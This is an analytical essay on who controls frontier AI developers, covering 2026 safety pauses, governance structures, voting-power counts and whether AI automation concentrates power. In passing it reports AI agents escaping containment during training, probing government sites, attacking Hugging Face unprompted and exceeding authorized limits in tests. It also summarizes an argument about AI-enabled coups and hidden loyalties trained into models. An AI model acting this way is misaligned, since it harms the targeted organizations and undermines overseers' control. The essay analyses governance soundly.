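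- On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out a Critical cyber capability in its upcoming Astra model. It slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet tighter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).
- On August 18 it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28.
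- In late September it paused the remaining training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. Press reports connect this to an agent that had reached the internet during a training run on September 20, and to earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites.
- It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorized to do. OpenAI confirmed in November that it was holding the model back.

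Altman announced the August pause himself. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, he wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". The chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, briefed journalists. OpenAI's own account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), does not mention the board, the committee or the advisory group. The November post mentions the committee's general oversight role and the withheld model, but does not connect the two. No public account establishes who ordered the late September pause.

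Paul Christiano joined the committee on September 9, about two weeks before OpenAI's broadest pause and less than three weeks before the press reported that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. He may have argued for both decisions, given the warning he published the day he joined, but the containment failure on September 20 is enough to explain the pause, and poor test results explain the withheld release.

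Staff on call can pause a single run in some cases without an executive's approval. Under the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts its safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Executives still decide how sensitive the alarms are and how much to spend on them. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

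The strictest rule in OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting it on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model, and OpenAI began to release it on September 3. OpenAI does not seem to have published the new framework by early December.

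Whether OpenAI followed the old rule depends on how strictly one reads it. It paused a significant number of Astra workloads but let others continue once they met the new security requirements, so development slowed without stopping. OpenAI can argue that it had specified the necessary safeguards by then, or that the rule did not apply until it formally designated Astra on September 1. The second argument is weak. OpenAI says it has treated earlier models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, and in August it was already applying its strictest security rules to Astra because the model might be Critical. The first is better, but it relies on OpenAI's own judgment that the safeguards were good enough.

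The chief executive's control of resources also affects these decisions. The framework makes him or his delegate responsible for funding the safety work. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI also moved resources toward safety during the August pause (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). If the team did lose staff or status in July, the advisory group might have had less evidence for challenging a release.

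### Anthropic, Meta and Google

On August 31 Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached real organizations during tests. It is unclear whether the board or the trust took part in the decision. The trust was entitled to regular briefings by then, so it should have heard about the breaches, but the right to be briefed doesn't include a vote.

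Dario Amodei argued in September that the industry should slow its pace, and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. According to thezvi, Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus that it supports the evaluators but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. OpenAI's Sam Altman, by contrast, promised to act alone until the field agrees. In practice, both companies stopped some of their own work in August, after each discovered that its models had broken into other organizations' systems.

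Altman has also explained to employees three proposals the industry has discussed for controlling the pace of AI, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. Any shared rule would limit the chief executives who negotiate it, but if they can also withdraw from it, their boards will matter mainly when one of them wants to withdraw.

In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted Meta's speed with OpenAI's caution. But in September, ETV Bharat reported, Zuckerberg revealed that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together. It is unclear whether Meta's directors discussed the delay before he made it public. They could not have forced a delay on him for long because of his voting power.

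Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 with restricted access. The model was still in an evaluation period about a month later, when thezvi reviewed Anthropic's prospectus. No public account shows which of Google's councils set the restrictions or would have to approve a wider release.

### Whether the oversight bodies work unseen

In each of these cases, an executive or the company itself publicly presented the decision. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents or worrying test results, which suggests that executives were responding more to events than to scheduled reviews. However, the record might look the same if an oversight body were doing its job well, because executives would censor themselves, as Aghion and Tirole warn, and any remaining disagreement would be settled in a private meeting.

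Kolter's testimony is good evidence for this objection, because without Elon Musk's lawsuit the public might never have known about the committee's two requests. When so few of a committee's actions become public, a lack of reported changes is weak evidence that it changed nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that a committee changed half of a company's decisions and outsiders learned of one change in ten. The chance that they would hear of no changes in seven decisions is $(1-0.5\times0.1)^7$, or about 70%. If they learned of half the changes, the chance would be about 13%.

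Comparing companies gives the objection less support. Meta has no foundation, trust or safety committee that can veto releases, yet it delayed a model for safety reasons. An incident, a bad test result, fear of a lawsuit or an executive's own caution can also delay a model, so a pause at OpenAI does not show that its safety committee caused it.

OpenAI's practices before July also suggest that the committee did not strongly influence training. By its own account, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on the most advanced training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It tightened these rules only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The committee might not have known about the gap, or it might have asked for changes and not got them in time. Either way, it did not secure adequate controls before the attack. The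 delays Kolter described show that the committee influenced the schedule for particular models, which part-time directors can supervise more easily than the daily running of thousands of training jobs.

A pause also shows little about who would win a disagreement, because a safety committee has little reason to oppose one. The committee's power matters when executives want to restart training or release a model, as when OpenAI resumed its largest run on August 28 and began releasing Astra six days later. Public accounts of the restart do not show whether the committee approved it, objected or only heard about it.

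Better evidence may come from investigators. The Federal Trade Commission served demands on OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14 for documents about their safety incidents and safeguards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Minutes or messages showing that a committee had made executives delay a restart would be strong evidence that it influences decisions out of public view, while records showing that it learned of the pauses from the company's announcements would be strong evidence against this.

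## Which structures put command in the fewest hands

Executives made the publicly known safety decisions of 2026, but the number of people who could lawfully have forced a different decision varies widely between companies. The smallest deciding group is the fewest people who can force a given decision by acting together within the rules. In a club of nine that decides by simple majority, it is five people.

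A deciding group must be able to win even if everyone else turns up and votes against it, so a majority that depends on absences doesn't qualify. Its decision must also last. Seven of Meta's directors could dismiss Mark Zuckerberg, but he could then replace them and take his job back, so they are not a deciding group. The count leaves out anyone the group can replace at will, such as the SpaceX directors whose signatures Elon Musk needs, since he can pick others if they refuse.

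### Three decisions, company by company

Musk alone controls SpaceX, and therefore xAI. He has more than 82% of the votes, and Texas law normally requires two-thirds to amend a charter. Nobody inside the company can overrule him on a release, and nobody else can dismiss him.

Zuckerberg also controls Meta alone. He held 60.6% of its votes in November, according to *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026), so he can replace the board that employs him.

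At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold 52.7% of the votes. They can replace the board that employs Sundar Pichai, pass a charter amendment and decide whether Google DeepMind releases a model. As at Meta, an amendment that harmed another share class's special rights would also need that class's consent.

At Anthropic, the smallest group sure of being able to dismiss Dario Amodei is three trustees plus whoever must approve one of the trust's board seats. Three trustees are a majority whether the trust has four members, as in October, or all five. They choose new trustees by majority vote, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), and presumably choose directors the same way. Four of the seven directors must vote to dismiss Amodei. The trustees can replace directors who refuse, but Zinner reads the final prospectus as requiring an additional approval for one of the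 trust's four seats, so three trustees acting alone are sure of only three seats, one short of a majority. Zinner publishes with a bot as co-author, which is a reason for caution, though Zvi Mowshowitz read the October filing in a similar way.

Changing Anthropic's charter takes more people, because the board must propose the change and a majority of the general vote must pass it. Seven people can do it: four founders, who direct the founders' 50.1% of the vote, and three trustees, who can supply the rest of the board majority. Five might be enough if one director from the trust's side joined the four founders, since the founders fill the other three seats needed for a majority, but the trustees could replace that director before the shareholders voted. An older charter protected the trust's own terms more strictly. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a LessWrong post about that charter,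 found that changing those terms took a stockholder threshold and 75% of the board, which would be six directors on a board of seven.

The founders became part of this count only recently. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) finds no special founder share in the first of the prospectus's seven drafts. After the listing, each founder's own stock carries about 1.6% of the total vote, Financial Express reports. With the special share, the seven would have about 61% if they all agreed. Without it, the total vote would be smaller and their stock would carry about 22%, so a charter change would need the trustees, the founders and a good many outside investors.

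The founders and employees together may also be able to overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz maintains in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If so, the group that could overrule it consists of four founders and an uncertain number of employees.

At OpenAI, six of the Foundation's 11 directors can replace the company's board and, through it, dismiss Sam Altman. They can presumably also settle a disputed release, because the safety committee is part of the Foundation's board. Amending the company's charter normally requires a majority of shareholder votes in addition to board approval, and the Foundation had only about 26% in October 2025. Microsoft's 27% would have brought the total to 53%. Without Microsoft, the Foundation would have needed more than half of the remaining shareholders' votes.

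Far fewer people are needed to approve a release if it goes ahead before anyone objects. At OpenAI, Altman or his delegate is enough. At Anthropic, under the 2025 rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. The trustees have little power to step in at short notice because, under the prospectus, they have no authority over day-to-day management and strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). However, the trust must approve any release that Anthropic justifies by comparison with rivals' models.

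### Chinese developers with and without the state

Liang Wenfeng is a group of one at DeepSeek, since his direct stake is just large enough to change the charter as well.

Zhang Yiming can replace ByteDance's directors alone. He may not be able to amend the charter of its Cayman parent, because Cayman law requires at least two-thirds of the votes and the public estimate from 2021 put his share only at more than half. No founder of Alibaba can replace its board alone, but a majority of the Alibaba Partnership, which can secure most of the board seats, could presumably dismiss the chief executive.

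Some of these counts change when the state is included. Officials have no right under company law to appoint Liang's successor or amend DeepSeek's charter, so those counts stay at one. But Liang also needs the regulator's registration to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, so that count becomes Liang plus however many officials must agree. Officials can stop a launch or a foreign sale without him, and nobody outside the government knows how many officials that takes.

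This makes DeepSeek look less like a one-man company, but the same adjustment applies in America, where a letter from one cabinet secretary took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June. Unlike DeepSeek, Anthropic could have challenged the order in court with some hope of winning.

### How much one vote is worth

The number of people in a group doesn't show how power is divided among them. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, proposed a way to measure this in *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965). One of his examples was the board of Nassau County, New York, whose six members cast 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, with 58 needed to win. Any two of the three members with the most votes could win together, so the member with 21 votes, 18% of the total, could never change a result.

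The Banzhaf index works through every way in which the voters could split between yes and no. For each voter $i$, it counts the splits in which switching that one vote would change the outcome. If that number is $\eta_i$, the voter's share of the power is

$$\beta_i=\frac{\eta_i}{\sum_j \eta_j}.$$

Zuckerberg's vote always decides the result at Meta, so his voting power index is 1 and every other shareholder's is 0, as they would be if he owned the whole company. Musk's index at SpaceX is also 1.

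Anthropic's Founder LLC gets 1 in the general vote for the same reason. Within the LLC, a founder's vote changes the result only when the other six split 3–3, which happens in 20 of the 64 ways they can vote. This is true of all seven founders, so each has one-seventh of the bloc's power, about 14%. If Dario and Daniela Amodei always voted together, the pair would have one-third of the power, slightly more than their two-sevenths of the votes, and each of the other five would drop to about 13%.

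On OpenAI's Foundation board, each of the 11 directors has one-eleventh of the voting power if they all vote independently. If the nine who also sit on the company's board vote as a bloc, the bloc has all the voting power and the other two directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, have none.

The index is less reliable when nobody has a majority, as at Alphabet if Page and Brin disagree. If the other shareholders voted as one bloc, any two of the three could outvote the third, so each would have a third of the power. If the others were thousands of small holders voting independently at random, their votes would split almost evenly. Page's two-point lead over Brin would then decide nearly every disagreement between them, and the index would give Page almost all the power. Real shareholders are somewhere in between, since large funds often vote alike, so a precise figure for Page would be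 meaningless.

### The count on paper and the assessment in practice

The release column below applies when others object. If nobody objects, one person can release a model at every developer in the table except Anthropic, where it takes two.

| Developer | Dismiss the chief executive | Change the charter | Release a model over objections | Who commands in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (SpaceX) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Musk |
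| Meta | 1 | 1 | 1 | Zuckerberg |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 1 | 1, plus officials for a public service in China | Liang, within official prohibitions |
| ByteDance | 1 | 1 if Zhang has two-thirds of the votes | 1, plus officials for a public service in China | Zhang, within official prohibitions |
| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | 2 | 2 | 2 | Pichai on most matters; Page and Brin if they agree |
| Anthropic | 3 trustees, plus an approval for one seat | 7 | 3 trustees, plus an approval for one seat | Amodei with his co-founders; the trust is untested |
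| OpenAI | 6 | 6, plus Microsoft or many others | 6 | Altman on most matters; the safety committee has delayed models |

Musk and Zuckerberg rank the same in practice as on paper, as do the two Chinese founders, leaving aside the state's role. OpenAI's rank changes the most. Its command is among the most dispersed on paper, but Altman makes the release decisions, picks the people who advise him on them and has already survived one dismissal. He still ranks below Musk, because directors won concessions from him in 2023 and the committee has requested and obtained delays.

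At Google DeepMind, by contrast, command is slightly more concentrated in practice than on paper, passing from Page and Brin to Pichai, who was able to reorganize the laboratory by memo. He has that freedom only while Page and Brin are content with him.

Anthropic's place depends on the decision. On paper, three trustees and one approval are enough to dismiss Amodei, but a dismissal that four or more founders opposed would probably not last, given their hold on the general vote and the loyalty of long-serving staff. Dismissing him would therefore realistically take more people, perhaps seven or more. Releases take fewer, since Amodei and one colleague normally decide. The evidence is thin in both directions. The seven founders have never split in public, and if they always follow Amodei, Anthropic belongs beside OpenAI.

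At both OpenAI and Anthropic, dismissing a popular chief executive takes more people in practice than the documents require, and releasing a model takes fewer. Overseers often stay silent, which counts as consent under the documents.

### What a count of heads leaves out

The count treats six directors as six independent judgments, but they may not be independent if the person they supervise chose them. Fortune states that Altman selected OpenAI's current board, which goes further than the trial evidence about its first three members. At Anthropic, the trust elected Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell to the board, but both have a financial interest in the company, which trustees are not allowed to have. Hastings holds a small number of stock units, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the listing, Financial Express reports. Liddell also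 proposed to buy stock.

Fried, a scholar whom Fortune interviewed, gives a reason not to discount the paper count too heavily. He concedes that OpenAI's present Foundation directors are unlikely to do anything drastic, but argues that a structure has to work for decades, under successors who may be less congenial. He cites Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, as a warning. New directors may not share their predecessors' loyalties, but they will inherit the right to replace OpenAI's board. The last column of the table is therefore more useful for assessing risks over the next two years, and the other columns for assessing risks in 2040.

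Overlapping members make a structure look more dispersed than it is, as the index shows for OpenAI. Anthropic's trustees and directors are separate people, but Zinner reports that the trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before appointing a new trustee. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. The notice gives management's side time to argue against a candidate, though not a veto.

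Having several overseers also adds much less protection than it seems to if they all rely on the same information. If a safety committee, a board and a trust all use the same staff report, an error in it misleads all three. A single director with her own engineers might catch more errors than they would.

Finally, the count ignores people who can stop a decision but not make one. Meta was a clear example in the autumn of 2026. In October its board approved a plan to give every shareholder one new non-voting Class C share per share held, according to Fakti's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg's Billion-Dollar Scheme*, which relays Bloomberg. Zuckerberg could then have sold all his Class C shares without losing any votes, cutting his stake in the company from about 13.5% to under 7%. The smallest stake that keeps him a voting majority would have fallen from about 9% to about 4.5%.

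Shareholders filed ten lawsuits, led by investors including the Californian teachers' pension fund CalSTRS. Meta agreed not to issue the Class C shares until a trial starting on April 19, 2027 ends, which also delays a planned $60 billion share sale to pay for AI, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*. Shareholders whose voting-power index is zero thus delayed the plan of a founder whose index is 1. They have not stopped it, since Meta could still amend its charter in January and may win the case, but the company dropped a similar plan in 2017 after a legal challenge.

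Money alone gives investors less control. Anthropic's listing and the private sale alongside it together raised nearly $120 billion, according to Zinner, but the buyers cannot elect a single director without the founders. Seven companies in the private sale, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, took only non-voting stock.

### Whether automated research would leave executives needing fewer people

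The leverage that OpenAI's staff had in November 2023 may not last. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, because it would no longer need many people to cooperate. Their subject is mainly the control of states, but heads of AI developers are among the people they worry about. Applied to a company, the argument runs:

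1. Executives now need the cooperation of many skilled employees, who can refuse, leave or warn outsiders.
2. AI systems will come to do most of the research and engineering.
3. Those systems will obey whoever commands them, openly or through loyalties hidden in training.
4. A few people will have the strongest systems before anyone else does.
5. So the people with formal command will need hardly anyone's consent.

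The claim about staff is only partly right, because employees have rarely stopped a chief executive. If automation removed their leverage, the loss would matter, but less than the events of 2023 suggest.

Evidence about research is quickly shifting in the argument's favor. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. That figure probably overstates Claude's role, because people supervised the work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic also reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. But writing code is only part of research, and people still decide what to build.

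Other evidence shows how much AI research still depends on people. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated research intern, which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. A person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

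The companies have not shrunk either. OpenAI has nearly six times as many employees as it had in November 2023. Sales growth explains much of the hiring, but a company that expected to do without its staff soon would probably hire more slowly.

In 2023, all but 25 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed the letter threatening to leave. A rough calculation shows how much of the work AI would have to do before those 25 could run the company alone. If AI does a fraction $a$ of all the work and people are interchangeable, the company needs $(1-a)\times 770$ employees. At 26% automation it needs about 570, and 25 would be enough only at around 97%. This exaggerates how safe the staff's leverage is, because a company can survive for some months on much less than its normal output. It also ignores the possibility that the 25 lacked some essential skill.

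The claim about obedience is the weakest at present, since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without orders and sometimes overstepped their authorized limits in tests. An executive who replaced loyal staff with such systems would be taking a large risk. But developers are working hard to make their systems follow instructions, and if they succeed, this obstacle would disappear. Whether power becomes more concentrated would then depend on whose instructions the systems accept and whether they refuse some orders no matter who gives them.

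Hidden loyalties could also give power to people an executive wouldn't choose, because a few engineers who train a model are better placed to plant a hidden loyalty than a chief executive who doesn't write code.

Access to some models, such as Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Astra, is already restricted. This is often sensible, since a model that helps people break into networks should not go to everyone. But it also means that a company's leaders can use capabilities that outsiders, and perhaps their own overseers, cannot.

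Even if all the premises held, the conclusion would be too strong, because executives depend on more than staff. A developer with 50 employees would need chips, electricity and permission to sell just as much as one with 5,000. Automation might therefore move leverage from employees to suppliers and governments, which have shown less interest than employees in who is chief executive.

AI could also help the overseers. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a board defers to management mainly because getting the facts takes so much effort. AI that could read every test result and internal message for OpenAI's safety committee would greatly reduce that effort, provided that the committee had its own access to the models and records. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend a similar arrangement, in which several parties, not just one, have strong capabilities, along with audits for hidden loyalties.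 If the committee lacked its own access, management would benefit first and the information gap between them would widen.

### The case for few hands, and the case against

Besides having clear responsibility and freedom from investors, a group of one or two can act quickly. If a model goes wrong on a weekend, Musk or Zuckerberg can shut it down without waiting for a quorum. Anthropic's leaders have some of the same freedom from investors. According to NDTV Profit, the company warns investors that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Investors cannot vote its leaders out for doing so.

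Investors do not seem to lose by this on average. Lichtenberg reports figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Over their first three years, companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with one class trailed by 2.4. That is decent evidence that founder control is compatible with good returns, but not that it causes them, since founders of the most promising companies can demand more votes. Three years is also too short to reveal a founder who declines with age, and shareholder returns do not measure any harm to people who own no shares.

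The weak point in the case for few hands is that a company can require several people to approve a release while letting any one of them stop it. Suppose three people each have a veto and each would recognize a dangerous model half the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one stops it is 87.5%, compared with 50% for a single decision-maker. The drawback is more needless delay. If each would wrongly block one safe model in ten, three vetoes would block about 27% of safe models instead of 10%.

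Whether three vetoes are worth the delay depends on how much worse a dangerous release is than a late one, and on whether the three veto holders judge independently. If they rely on the same report and work for the same employer, the benefit would be closer to that of a single veto. Supporters of concentrated control can fairly add that a developer with three vetoes may fall behind one with none.

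The case against concentrated control is strongest when one person can both start and stop work, because nobody else can correct a mistaken decision to do either. Musk and Zuckerberg now have both powers. OpenAI's safety committee comes closest to having a separate power to stop work, though the rest of the Foundation's board can remove its members.
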